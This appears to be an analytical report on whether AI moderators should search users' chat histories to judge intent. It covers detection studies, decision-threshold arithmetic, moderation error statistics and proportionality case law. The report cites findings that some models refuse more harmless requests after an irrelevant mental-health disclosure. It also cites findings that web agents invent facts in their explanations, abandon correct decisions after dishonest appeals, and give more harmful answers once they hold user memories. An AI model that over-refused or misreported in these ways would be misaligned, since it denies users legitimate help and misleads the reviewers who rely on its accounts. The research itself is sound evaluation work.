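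The third detector caught 75.0%, slightly more than the second, without inferring intent. It recorded only what the assistant's answers had given the user over time, not the user's stated reasons. Isak and Dressman designed it this way because anyone can claim to be a student doing research. Their result suggests that an account's history may be better evidence of what someone is now able to do than of what they want. That may be enough for some kinds of misuse, because few people collect all the parts of a dangerous thing by accident. But knowing what a user has obtained doesn't help distinguish a stalker from a process server, since both want the same address.

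Reading more of the history is not always better, either. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) reports a very small test with one model, in which a monitor wrongly flagged 7 of 14 harmless but suspicious-looking histories when it read everything, and only 3 when it read selected excerpts. This fits the Oxford results above, where the monitor that worked from quotations had the best timing, and OpenAI's summaries rely on a similar idea. Excerpts protect privacy only in part, because software still has to go through the whole history to choose them, but an employee who reviews the case afterwards could read far less of it.

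### Histories that mislead

True information about a user can make a judgment less accurate. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave AI assistants memories from everyday conversations about hobbies, routines, work and plans, then sent them harmful requests. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 14.5% of the requests without memories and to between 24.5% and 29.3% with them, depending on the memory system. Across five models, the relative increase ranged from 15.8% to 243.7%. One assistant had stored the fact that the user went hiking, so it mistook a harmful request for an innocent question about campfires.

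When Guo and colleagues added conversations on a single theme, such as money trouble, depression or loneliness, to the model's memory, harmful answers became more common mainly for requests on related subjects. A related memory provides a context in which the request makes sense.

The custody case in the address example could mislead a moderator in the same way. The case could be real, and the man could still be planning to wait outside his ex-girlfriend's house. A legitimate reason for a request doesn't rule out a bad one, and people who stalk former partners often have legal business with them.

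This experiment tested older models acting as assistants that try to suit their users. A moderator told to look for danger might be harder to reassure, and could instead be too suspicious. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) found errors of that kind. Yildirim gave AI agents 176 tasks in harmful and harmless versions. Some agents saw only the task. Others also saw a short, bland biography of the user, a project coordinator who likes films and travel. A third group saw the same biography with one more sentence: "I have a mental health condition."

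Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% of the harmless tasks with no information about the user, 38.1% with the bland biography, and 46.0% with the biography and the extra sentence. Its refusals of harmful tasks hardly changed, going from 94.3% to 95.5%, although they had little room to rise. So the added information about this user mainly made the model refuse many more legitimate requests. The biography alone accounted for more than half of that increase, though it contained nothing relevant.

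Other models reacted differently. DeepSeek 3.2 refused 47.7% of the harmful tasks without a biography and 61.9% with the disclosure, a real gain in safety. The effect of the extra sentence was modest overall, and too small to be statistically reliable for some models. Yildirim does not claim that stigma caused the effect. The models may have treated the sentence as a sign that the user was vulnerable and needed more care. In tests on three of the models, mentioning a physical disability or a chronic illness instead did not consistently produce the same result.

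A moderator that behaved like Opus 4.5 would be more suspicious of ordinary requests from people who had previously told a chatbot about their mental health. Searches of account history will often find such disclosures, because people tell chatbots a lot about their health. A moderator that read only the request would avoid this problem unless the user mentioned the condition there.

### Agents that go looking

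In the tests so far, the model was given the extra information, but in a real investigation the moderator has to notice that it needs more evidence, find it and use it. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) introduces MIRAGE, a benchmark that tests this. It has 750 tasks: 300 about edits to Wikipedia, 300 about refunds and fraud in an online shop, and 150 about moderating Reddit.

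In each task, the agent sees some information at once and can find the rest only by opening other pages. What it sees first often points to the wrong decision. In one shop task, a customer has returned half of 30 orders, which looks like fraud until the agent opens the order history and sees that every return was an exchange for a different size. In a Reddit task, a spam filter has flagged a user for posting the same software project in three forums. The user's history shows that the posts were weeks apart, each had new content, and the software was free. In both cases, a wider search clears the person under suspicion, which is the strongest reason to want a moderator that can search well.

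Sakib and colleagues tested eight models on a sample of 115 tasks: Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash and 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen-3, and Mistral Large and Mistral Small 4. The sample's 30 Reddit tasks are the most relevant here because they require the agent to look at users' profiles or past posts as well as the flagged post. The models' decisions scored between 44% and 77%, with partial credit for a reasonable alternative. Their reasoning scored much lower, between 10% and 34%. Another language model scored the reasoning by checking the explanations against the facts that should have settled the case, and its scores agreed closely with those of human experts.

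So the agents were often right without having found out why. One set of six tasks depended entirely on a user's history. In an example of this type, someone asks for the fastest way to build up credit, and his posts from the previous seven weeks show that he is in the middle of a bankruptcy, which makes the usual advice harmful. On these six tasks the models' decisions scored 70.8%, but their reasoning scored 5.0%, and they opened only about a quarter of the pages they needed. They were apparently guessing well from the surface. (These are cases of giving good advice, so they don't show whether an agent can recognize malice in someone's past posts.)

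The agent's explanation matters even when its guess is right, because a human reviewer reads it before deciding whether to ban someone. In 12.6% of all runs, the explanation contained made-up facts, such as a figure that appeared on none of the pages the agent had visited or a link it had never opened. On the shop tasks, GPT-5.1 did this in 32% of runs. A reviewer who trusted an invented detail about a user's past could ban the user, or call the police, over something that never happened.

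Sakib and colleagues also tried telling the agents roughly where to look. This improved decisions by an average of 7.9 percentage points on the Reddit tasks and 11.4 on the shop tasks, so a better search leads to better decisions in some settings. On the Wikipedia tasks the average gain was zero, and five of the eight models got worse. The hints helped the agents find more of the evidence there, but it contradicted a plausible first impression that the agents seem to have had trouble giving up. This is a serious weakness in an investigator, because a search is most useful when it overturns the first impression.

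The agents gave up correct decisions more readily than they corrected wrong ones. In tests, GPT-5.1 reversed 60% of its correct decisions after a dishonest appeal from the user, which is a bad sign for moderators that ask users to explain themselves. When agents had decided wrongly and then received good evidence of the mistake, they rarely corrected it fully, and the best rate for any model was 11.1%.

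Newer models than these exist and may well investigate better. But the same failures appeared in small and large models and across two generations, so it would be unwise to assume without testing that the newer models avoid them.

MIRAGE is the closest of these experiments to a search of the open web, but its agents worked on closed copies of the sites, where every profile belonged to the user in question. On the open web, a moderator that found the post about a crime novel would first have to work out whether its author was the man who asked for the address. The agents did poorly on one version of this problem. When they had to notice that three Wikipedia accounts were acting together, their decisions scored 10.2%, the lowest result in the benchmark.

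### Checking a guess about intent

To test whether context helps a moderator infer intent, researchers need cases in which they know what the person intended, and these are hard to find. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* examined 42 collections of posts used to train or test detectors of hate speech and bullying. In 20 of them, the instructions to labellers mentioned intent. In 15, labellers saw some context, such as the surrounding conversation or details about the author. Only three collections met both conditions and also labelled the target of the abuse.

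Detectors trained on such labels learn the judgments of strangers who often saw only the post. The detectors also used little context. Of 168 papers describing them, 16 used information about the post's author, and three used as many as six of the ten kinds of context covered by the review. This matters because social networks' rules often depend on intent as well as words. Instagram, for example, allows people to share hate speech in order to condemn it.

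More context would not automatically fix the labels. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* points out that people interpret the same background differently, so labellers who see more of it may disagree more, even though some of their disagreements come from a lack of context. The review covers work up to early 2024, before most of the models in this section existed, so its conclusion that software cannot reliably infer intent from a short text may be partly out of date. Current models understand sarcasm and exaggeration much better than the older detectors did, though they still can't recover a reason that the user left out.

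The newer benchmarks avoid the labelling problem by inventing the users. In the Oxford transcripts, a researcher's script gives the user a harmful goal, and Isak and Dressman generated their misuse with automated attackers. OpenAI's test conversations imitate high-risk situations. These experiments show that context helps a monitor identify an intent that was deliberately written into the text. Real users are less consistent. They exaggerate, change their minds and write things they may not mean. After two months of messages, an investigation by detectives and a guilty plea, it was still unclear whether the former Goldman Sachs analyst would have carried out his plan.

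OpenAI could run a more realistic test. The police must have learned something about many of the people in its 200-odd referrals, such as whether they owned the weapons they described or had approached anyone. OpenAI could compare those findings with what its reviewers concluded from the flagged conversation alone and after reading the history. The comparison would leave out everyone the reviewers decided not to report, so OpenAI would also need to follow up a sample of those cases, as far as it could without investigating people it had just cleared.

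## How do the costs of mistakes compare?

Very few users are dangerous, so a moderator that rarely makes mistakes about harmless people can still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Whether a search is worth doing depends on how many wrongly flagged people it clears and how bad each kind of mistake is.

In an invented example, a service has 100 million users, of whom 1,000 are dangerous. Screening requests alone catches 60% of the dangerous users and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. The moderator can then search account histories. A search correctly flags 80% of the dangerous users it covers, but also wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones.

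| What the moderator does | Dangerous users flagged | Harmless users flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screens requests only | 600 | about 100,000 | 0.6% |
| Screens requests, then searches everyone flagged | 480 | about 5,000 | 8.8% |
| Searches all 100 million users | 800 | about 5 million | 0.016% |
| Searches everyone flagged, but repeats some of the first screen's errors | 480 | about 20,000 | 2.3% |

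If the moderator searches the histories of only the flagged users, it clears about 95,000 harmless people but also wrongly clears 120 dangerous ones. It opens about 100,600 histories, or roughly 210 for each dangerous user it confirms. Searching everyone finds another 320 dangerous users, but only about one in 6,000 of the people that search flags is dangerous.

The precision stays low because so few users are dangerous to begin with. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) uses the likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which a screen flags dangerous people divided by the rate at which it flags harmless ones. The ratio is 600 for the request-only screen (60% divided by 0.1%) and 16 for the search. Each step multiplies the odds that a user is dangerous by its ratio. The odds start at 1 to 100,000, rise to about 1 to 167 after the flag, and reach about 1 to 10 after the search.

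A ratio of 16 is generous. Pollanen estimates ratios of about 2 to 6 for the tools that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit violence before trial. Rescaling a tool's scores doesn't raise its ratio, and the same limit applies to human judgment.

The table's last row is probably more realistic than its second. Each of the 100,000 harmless people with flags wrote something that looked dangerous, so they aren't a random sample. A novelist whose question about stalking sets off the first screen may have a whole history about the same novel. If the search keeps 20% of the false flags, its ratio falls to 4, which is within Pollanen's range.

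Some evidence for this comes from software that detects when an attacker has hijacked an AI agent. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), attacks made up 2% of cases. When the harmless cases were ordinary, 11.7% of the cases one detector flagged were attacks. That share fell to 3.9% when all the harmless cases resembled attacks.

### When to act on a flag

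Low precision doesn't always make it wrong to act. Call the cost of a false alarm C_FP and the cost of a miss C_FN, and let p be the probability that a user is dangerous. If the moderator acts, its expected loss is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it does nothing, its expected loss is p × C_FN. Acting is better when the second number is larger, which happens when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Researchers who study medical decisions proposed the same rule for deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) derives it from the benefit of treating a sick patient and the harm of treating a healthy one, but notes that doctors haven't widely used it.

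Suppose that a false alarm does 10 units of harm and a miss does 1,000. The moderator should then act only if the chance that a user is dangerous is above 10/1,010, or about 1%. A flagged user has a 0.6% chance of being dangerous, so the moderator should leave that user alone. If a search confirms the flag, the chance rises to 8.8%, and the moderator should act even though roughly ten in eleven such users are not dangerous.

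People who run moderation teams accept similar trade-offs. TSPA's *Metrics for Content Moderation*, a guide from a professional association for the field, says it may be worth accepting several false positives for every miss when someone faces an imminent risk of serious physical harm.

### What a search is worth

A search's value is how much it reduces the expected loss. Without a search, the moderator should leave all 100,600 flagged users alone, so it misses 600 dangerous people, a loss of 600,000 units. With a search, it misses 120 of them (120,000 units) and wrongly acts against 5,000 harmless people (50,000 units). The search therefore reduces the loss by 430,000 units, or about 4.3 units per flagged user. If it repeats the first screen's errors, the reduction is only about 2.8 units per flagged user.

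In general, if the moderator would otherwise do nothing, and would act on a suspicious result, a search is worth

s × p × C_FN − f × (1 − p) × C_FP,

where s is the share of dangerous users whom the search confirms and f is the share of harmless users whom it wrongly confirms.

The calculation so far leaves out the harm of the intrusion itself. A search is worth doing only if opening someone's history does less than 4.3 units of harm on average, including harm to the other people in it. A false alarm is set at 10 units here, so the search isn't worth doing if having a stranger read a year of your conversations is even half as bad as a false alarm.

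Searching the history of an unflagged user has no benefit, because the moderator should leave the user alone whatever it finds. The first screen missed 400 dangerous people among 99.9 million unflagged users, so the chance that any given unflagged user is dangerous is about one in 250,000. A suspicious search result raises that chance to about one in 16,000, which is still far below 1%.

*The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) describes the same situation in medicine. A test is useful only when the probability of disease is between two thresholds. Below the lower threshold, a doctor should neither test nor treat, because even a positive result wouldn't justify treatment. Above the upper threshold, the doctor should treat without testing.

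This version of the calculation assumes that a search returns only yes or no. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, shows that treating a graded test this way understates the value of testing. A search might occasionally find a written plan with a name and a date, which is much stronger evidence than a typical suspicious result. So the value of searching an unflagged user isn't exactly zero, but the moderator would have to open a very large number of harmless histories for each plan it found.

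### Other costs and other base rates

The cost of a false alarm depends on what the moderator does next. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example that more false alarms may be acceptable when they lead to a callback before a large money transfer than when they block routine calls.

If the moderator only gives a more cautious answer, a false alarm might do 1 unit of harm. The threshold then drops to 0.1%, so the moderator should be cautious with everyone it flags. After a reassuring search, the chance that a flagged user is dangerous is still about 0.13%. This is above the threshold, so the search can't change the decision and there is no reason to do it.

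A referral to the police might cost a harmless person 100 units. If a miss costs 1,000 units, the threshold is then 9.1%, and the 8.8% chance after a suspicious search falls just short. The moderator would need stronger evidence, such as an explicit threat against a particular person. With the cost of a miss unchanged, the search can change the decision only if a false alarm costs between about 1.3 and 96 units.

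The result is just as sensitive to the base rate. If there are 100 dangerous users instead of 1,000, a flagged user has a 0.95% chance of being dangerous after a search finds something suspicious, which is slightly too low to act on at the original costs. If there are 10,000, the moderator should act on every flag, even when a search finds nothing. The search is useless in both cases because its result doesn't change what the moderator should do. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) lists accuracy, the threshold for a positive result and the base rate as the factors that affect how often a screen makes mistakes. A company can improve its accuracy and choose its threshold, but it has to guess the base rate, so it should check whether a search still makes sense across a range of guesses.

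### Do catastrophes outweigh everything else?

One objection is that some misses do far more than 1,000 units of harm. If one user might be planning an attack that would kill thousands of people, wrongly suspending even a million accounts could seem justified.

The objection's arithmetic is correct. Suppose there are still 1,000 dangerous users but missing one does a million units of harm. The threshold for action falls to 0.001%, so a suspicious search result justifies action even against a user whom the first screen didn't flag. Searching the unflagged users is then worth about 2.7 units per user. Unless the intrusion does more harm than that, the moderator should search everyone and act against 5 million harmless people.

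But that example makes the harm 1,000 times worse without making it any rarer, and the number of dangerous people matters as much as the size of the harm. People who would and could kill thousands are much less common than people who might hurt an ex-girlfriend. If only one of the 100 million users is that dangerous, and a miss still does a million units of harm, a search is again worth 4.3 units for a flagged user and nothing for an unflagged one.

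The cost of a miss should also include only the harm that acting would have prevented. If a ban would stop one attack in ten, the cost of a miss is a tenth of the attack's harm. A company that makes this adjustment should be careful not to discount the same harm twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn about similar double counting in medicine, where a doctor who defines a disease by its outcomes can count those outcomes in both the probability and the cost. Likewise, a company that counts people as dangerous only if they would carry out an attack shouldn't also reduce the cost of a miss because some people never carry out their plans.

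The harm from each false alarm probably wouldn't stay at 10 units, either, because the police couldn't follow up 5 million referrals and the real cases would be hard to find among them.

When a user needs the service's help to do harm, the severe harm that could follow from missing a dangerous user is mostly a reason to refuse the request. At a threshold of 0.001%, the moderator should withhold dangerous instructions from everyone it flags and keep withholding them even if a search finds nothing. Refusing does fairly little harm to a harmless user and doesn't require anyone to work out who is asking. The objection is stronger for someone who already has a weapon and only talks about it, since refusing to answer won't stop that person. Even then, a company would need a reason to think such people are common enough, and recognizable enough from their histories, to justify opening everyone else's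 histories.

### Who bears each mistake

*A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (The New York Times, 2022) describes a San Francisco father who photographed his toddler's genital infection in February 2021. A nurse had the family send pictures to the doctor. The father's phone copied the photographs to Google, whose software flagged them as possible child sexual abuse material. Google disabled his account two days after he took them. It also reported him to the US clearinghouse for such material, as the law requires, and the San Francisco police obtained warrants for everything in his account, including his searches, messages and location history.

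The police concluded that no crime had occurred. The investigator had tried to contact Mark, but his phone number and email address, both provided by Google, no longer worked. He also lost more than a decade of emails, contacts and photographs, and he couldn't get the security codes for many of his other accounts. Google refused to restore his account even after he sent it the police report.

Google said in a statement to Gizmodo that child safety experts review flagged content and consult paediatricians, and that it reinstates accounts when it has made an error. It stood by its decision about Mark.

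The costs of mistakes like this fall on different people:

- A false alarm falls on the harmless user and on others who relied on the account. It also takes up reviewers' and detectives' time, which a real victim may have needed.
- A miss falls mainly on the victim and the victim's family, who may never have used the service.
- The intrusion falls on everyone whose history the moderator opens and on the people they wrote about.
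- The company may pay for a miss through lawsuits and bad publicity, but it usually pays little for a false alarm.

Mark asked a lawyer about suing Google and decided it was probably not worth $7,000. OpenAI, by contrast, faces more than 30 lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. After a miss like that, a company has a strong reason to give little weight to false alarms. If it counts each false alarm as 1 unit instead of 10, it will act against all 100,600 flagged users in the example.

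The medical version of the rule avoids some of this problem. Djulbergovic and colleagues let patients decide how much weight to give the harms of treatment, and the patient who might suffer a side effect is also the one the treatment might save. With an AI moderator, the company chooses the weights for both the harmless user and the possible victim.

A false alarm can also do much more harm in some places than in others. The digital rights group EFF notes that Google could wrongly report parents to corrupt police or an authoritarian government, and that gay and transgender parents may face hostile local officers. A police search can turn up drug use or another offence that nobody suspected. A company that treats every false referral as equally harmful will underestimate the harm to these people.

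### Why a long history looks suspicious

The wider search made Mark look worse. According to EFF, Google employees looked through all his photographs of family and friends and found a private video from six months earlier that Google also considered problematic. Mark didn't remember the video, but thought it probably showed his wife and son in bed one morning. The police had access to his whole account and found no crime.

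Most people have something in their files that would look bad to an already suspicious stranger. Karnam and colleagues collected ChatGPT histories that averaged about 460 conversations per person. Suppose each harmless conversation has a 0.5% chance of containing something that looks sinister out of context, and these chances are independent (both assumptions are invented). About 90% of people with 460 conversations would then have at least one that looked sinister.

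Requiring more evidence protects infrequent users much more than frequent ones. If the moderator needs three sinister-looking conversations before it flags someone, it still flags about 40% of people with 460 conversations, but fewer than 0.2% of those with 46. Someone who confides in a chatbot every day has far more chances to look dangerous than someone who uses it twice a month to fix a spreadsheet.

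*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) gives a larger example. A system checks 1,000 facts about each person, and an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each one. The chance of matching 15 facts chosen in advance is about 3 in 10^35. But if the system flags everyone who matches any 15 of the 1,000, it flags about 226 innocent people in every million. In another of the paper's examples, people in one neighbourhood are four times as likely to match each fact as people in another, and the system raises about 23 times as many false alerts about them.

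A good reviewer does more than count matches, and can notice that three alarming conversations are all about the same novel. Still, the difference between the two rules matters for a search. In the address example, a moderator could decide beforehand to look only for threats against the ex-girlfriend or attempts to follow her. It would then have far fewer ways to be wrong than if it read everything the man has written, looking for anything bad.

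### Bans, appeals and the missing error rate

Anthropic published counts of its bans and appeals in *Platform Security* (2025) and then in *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), which it updated in January and July 2026.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
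| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and the share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled. These figures don't show that Anthropic became much less accurate, or that it is wrong about one ban in ten, because there were only about 35 appeals for every 1,000 bans in the first half of 2026, and nobody outside the company knows how many of the other bans were mistakes. Anthropic wrongly banned about 42,000 accounts if none of the unappealed bans were mistakes, and about 1.2 million if they were wrong as often as the appealed ones.

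People who appeal differ from people who don't. A scammer with 50 accounts may simply open another, while someone who has lost years of work has a good reason to complain. But an innocent person may also give up. TSPA notes that a low reversal rate can mean that most decisions were right or that users have stopped trying. Some companies also reverse correct decisions, for example when the owner of a hacked account gets it back. A company can also reject a good appeal. Mark appealed to Google twice and lost both times, so his ban would count as correct.

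Anthropic's ban totals also include accounts that broke its terms of service or its rules about which countries it serves, so they can't provide a false positive rate for a screen for violence.

Comparisons with other companies are no easier. Kieran Maynard analysed official reports from the largest platforms in the EU and found that they fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39% of the complaints they ruled on in the second half of 2025. These complaints covered all kinds of moderation decisions, and most involved TikTok, Meta and Google. According to Courthouse News, an outside EU appeals body overturned 70% of the decisions it reviewed in which platforms had refused to remove reported hate speech. Those cases included only decisions that someone had cared enough to dispute outside the platform. Meta's *Appealed content* says that the company doesn't offer appeals over child exploitation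 imagery, so its appeal figures leave out some of its most serious accusations.

A company could measure its mistakes by having a second reviewer check a random sample of its bans, including bans that nobody appealed. In 2018, civil society groups used the Santa Clara Principles' *An Open Letter to Mark Zuckerberg* to ask Facebook to publish the results of checks like these. Facebook replied that it audits its reviewers' decisions continuously, but it didn't give an error rate.

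Misses are much harder to measure. In the invented example, a random sample of 250,000 unflagged users would contain about one dangerous person, and the company would have to investigate everyone in the sample to find that person.

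## What does the proportionality test require?

The proportionality test requires a measure that limits someone's rights to pass four stages in order. Only the last stage weighs gains against losses, so a search that fails an earlier stage is unjustified even if its expected gains outweigh its losses. The test is therefore harder to pass than a simple comparison of gains and losses, which would justify any search, however intrusive, if the expected gain were large enough.

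The test began in the late nineteenth century, when Prussian administrative courts used it to limit the wide discretion that statutes gave the police. In the 1950s, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court began applying it to the statutes themselves. Canada's Supreme Court set out an influential version in *R v Oakes* (1986). Police had caught Oakes with a small amount of hashish oil, and the law presumed that anyone who possessed a drug intended to sell it unless they could prove otherwise. The court struck down the presumption because possessing a small amount of a drug doesn't make someone likely to be a dealer. A moderator that treated one question about an address as proof of stalking would make a similar mistake.

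The European Convention on Human Rights lets governments interfere with private life only where this is "necessary in a democratic society", which the European Court of Human Rights takes to include proportionality. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights explicitly requires proportionality. In a judgment on airline passenger data, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU, 2022) explained that any limit on a Charter right must have a basis in law and leave the essence of the right intact. The limit must also be necessary and serve a public interest or protect other people's rights.

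### A year of chats after one question

Suppose the man who asked how to find someone's address has also mentioned that his ex-girlfriend blocked his number. He hasn't threatened anyone. A moderator plans to read everything he has written to the chatbot in the past year.

The search first needs a legitimate aim, such as protecting the ex-girlfriend from violence. Satisfying a reviewer's curiosity about the man does not qualify. Courts rarely reject a measure at this stage, but how a company words its aim affects every later stage of the test. If the aim is "to understand the user", anything less than a complete search looks inadequate. If the aim is to find out whether he plans to hurt her, most of what he wrote that year is irrelevant.

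The second stage, suitability, requires that the search be able to help achieve the aim, though it doesn't have to be very accurate. If the moderator is only deciding whether to give the man her address, it can refuse without knowing anything else about him, so reading the year of chats doesn't help. If it is deciding whether to call the police, the search passes because the chats might contain a threat or a plan.

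The third stage, necessity, tests whether something less intrusive would work as well. Software could search the year of chats for the ex-girlfriend's name, staff could read only the last month, or the company could use a gentler option that involves no search. The company can reply that reading everything would find slightly more, which is nearly always true. If this test is applied strictly, a narrower search that is 95% as effective isn't an alternative, because it doesn't work equally well. In *Edwards Books* (1986), Canada's Supreme Court gave governments some further leeway by requiring them to limit a right only as little "as is reasonably possible". The CJEU uses tougher language for personal data and allows only what is "strictly necessary".

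The last stage is balancing. Even if only the full search would achieve the aim, its benefit must justify the harm to the man and to the other people in his chats. Here the extra 5% of effectiveness has to justify another eleven months of reading. That seems very hard to defend when the man has made no threat, and the search probably fails at this stage if it hasn't failed at an earlier one.

### How to do the weighing

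In *Proportionality* (2012), Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, argues that at the last stage of the test a judge should compare the additional safety a measure brings, given how likely it is to bring it, with the additional harm it does to the right it limits. He rejects comparing life with privacy in general, because life would always take priority. He also argues that the comparison should include milder alternatives, even ones that achieve a little less.

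Barak had used this reasoning in 2006, in a case about a law that stopped many Palestinians from the occupied territories from living in Israel with their Israeli spouses. The government feared that some of them would help carry out attacks. Individual security checks would have stopped fewer attackers than a blanket ban, so Barak accepted that the ban passed the necessity stage. He still found it disproportionate, because the small gain in safety over individual checks did not justify so much harm to families. The court upheld the law six to five, with Barak in the minority.

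In that case, investigating people was the milder option. A moderator's search could also be milder if the alternative is to ban everyone who asks a worrying question. But it is harsher than withholding an address, if the company can do that instead.

The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy offers something closer to a formula. As Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, puts the underlying rule, the more a measure harms one right, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. He grades both sides as light, moderate or serious and gives these grades the values 1, 2 and 4. For the man's chats, the formula is

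W = I(privacy) / I(safety),

where I(privacy) is how seriously the search would interfere with his privacy, and I(safety) is how seriously a failure to search would harm the ex-girlfriend's safety. If W is above 1, privacy wins, and if it is below 1, safety wins. At exactly 1 there is a stalemate, and Alexy accepts that balancing then leaves the decision open.

Reading a year of chats is probably a serious interference, worth 4. An attack on the ex-girlfriend would also be serious, so W is 4/4, or 1, and the formula doesn't settle whether the chats may be read. A software search for her name alone might be a light interference, worth 1, so W would be 1/4 and the search could go ahead.

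This version assumes that the search would prevent an attack. Alexy's full formula also multiplies each side by the reliability of the factual beliefs behind it. A reliable belief counts as 1, a plausible one as 1/2, and one that is merely not evidently false as 1/4. The intrusion is certain, so only the safety side shrinks. The table shows W for three possible searches, using invented grades for intrusion.

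| Search | Intrusion | Belief that the search would protect her is not evidently false | Belief is plausible | Belief is reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software looks for her name | Light (1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Staff read the last month | Moderate (2) | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Staff read the whole year | Serious (4) | 4 | 2 | 1 |

One ambiguous question belongs in the first column of results, where the best result is a stalemate and only the search for her name reaches it. Reading the whole year never does better than a stalemate. That seems too strict when someone's life is in danger, but Alexy lets some rights, such as the right to life, weigh more than others from the start. If safety counts twice as much as privacy, every number in the table halves, and staff may read the whole year once they have reliable grounds to think that doing so would protect her.

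Alexy uses the numbers to illustrate judgments that a court has to defend with reasons, not as measurements, and he thinks a much finer scale would be impossible to understand. Such a coarse scale makes the formula a poor tool for rare dangers. In the invented service with 100 million users, a person flagged by the first screen has a 0.6% chance of being dangerous, but the lowest value on Alexy's scale is 1/4, about 40 times as high. A company that has a usable estimate of the probability should use that instead. The formula is better for explaining why stronger grounds can justify a deeper search.

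### What the EU's highest court has said about mass screening

In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the CJEU struck down an EU law that made phone and internet companies keep records of everyone's communications in case the police needed them. The records showed whom people contacted, when, how often and from where, but not what they said. Even so, according to the CJEU's *The Court of Justice declares the Data Retention Directive to be invalid* (2014), such records can reveal people's daily habits, movements and social relationships. The court thought that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim but the law went beyond what was strictly necessary. *Court rules Directive to be a serious and disproportionate interference with fundamental*, a note from the London barristers' chambers 5RB, lists safeguards that include firm criteria for how long companies keep the data and irreversible destruction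 afterwards.

A chatbot history contains the messages themselves, so it can reveal much more than those records. The CJEU treats that difference as important. In *Schrems* (2015), it held that a law giving public authorities general access to the content of communications violates the essence of the right to private life. A law that let the police browse everyone's chats would therefore probably fail before a court weighed its benefits.

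The CJEU has been more flexible when a measure exposes less or responds to a specific threat. The CJEU's *The Court of Justice confirms that EU law precludes national legislation requiring* (2020) summarizes its judgment in *La Quadrature du Net*, which covered several kinds of surveillance:

- Governments may not make companies keep everyone's traffic and location data as a routine precaution against crime.
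- They may do so for a limited time when the country faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable. Software may also analyse everyone's data in that situation. A court or an independent body must be able to review the order.
- To fight serious crime, they may require companies to keep the data of certain groups of people or areas, chosen on objective grounds.
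- They may collect someone's data in real time only if there is a valid reason to suspect that person of involvement in terrorism, and a court or independent body must normally approve this first.

The man's question about an address falls far short of the last of these standards. The ruling concerns what governments may order, so it doesn't directly stop a chatbot company from reading his history. Anthropic, for example, set its 30-day rule itself, as a condition of sale. But the court's reasoning suggests that scanning everyone with software and having an employee read one person's history need different justifications, and that the justification for reading a person's history should depend on something about that person.

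#### The passenger-data ruling

The closest case to an AI moderator is *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), about an EU directive under which airlines send passengers' booking details to government units. Software compares the details with databases and criteria for suspicious travel, and staff check the matches. In 2018 and 2019, they found that at least five in six of the people flagged by the software had been flagged by mistake.

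The CJEU called the passenger screening system an "undeniably serious" interference with privacy but allowed it to continue within narrow limits. The system's error rate did not make it unsuitable, because it had already identified some passengers who posed a risk. But the court said its suitability depended essentially on staff properly checking the matches. Human review is therefore part of what makes an inaccurate screen lawful, and a company that let software make referrals alone would lose that defence.

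A precision of at most 17% is still better than the 8.8% in the invented example of 100 million users, so a company might conclude that its system would pass. Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law site, points out that the court never said how many false positives would be too many. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, regretted in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022) that the court had let the directive stand.

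The CJEU also requires staff to have clear, objective criteria for deciding whether a match is real, and to keep records of their reviews. They may pass a match to the police only if they find grounds for reasonable suspicion. The software's criteria must take account of exonerating facts as well as incriminating ones. In the address example, that would mean looking for the custody case as well as for threats. OpenAI hasn't published its reviewers' criteria.

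Governments also may not use the booking details for open-ended data mining. The software may compare them only with databases of wanted people or objects, because a wider comparison could build a detailed profile of someone who had merely booked a flight. An AI moderator would be doing something similar if it looked up everyone who asked about an address.

The ruling also prohibits self-learning systems that can change their own criteria, or the weight they give them, without human intervention or review. The court based this ban on the directive's requirement that the criteria be "pre-determined", so it might not cover a language model if the developer fixes it before use and staff approve each update. The court was also concerned that if nobody can explain why a program flagged someone, staff can't check the match properly and the person can't challenge it. That concern applies to such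 a model much more clearly than the ban does.

Rules on old data would also limit a search of the year of chats. According to the CJEU's *The Court considers that respect for fundamental rights requires that the powers* (2022), governments may keep every passenger's details for six months. After that, they may keep them only for passengers about whom there is objective evidence of a risk. If the police later want to see someone's travel records, they generally need new evidence and approval from a court or an independent authority. By analogy, a moderator could search the man's recent chats more easily than last winter's, and an ambiguous question would not justify opening the older chats.

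#### Later rulings

The CJEU has since relaxed its position on internet addresses. EDRi's *CJEU saved the HADOPI* criticizes a 2024 judgment about France's anti-piracy agency, which uses these addresses to identify people who share films and music illegally. The court had previously allowed general retention of the addresses only for fighting serious crime. It now allows general retention for fighting any crime, if companies keep the addresses strictly separate from other data so that nobody can combine them into a profile.

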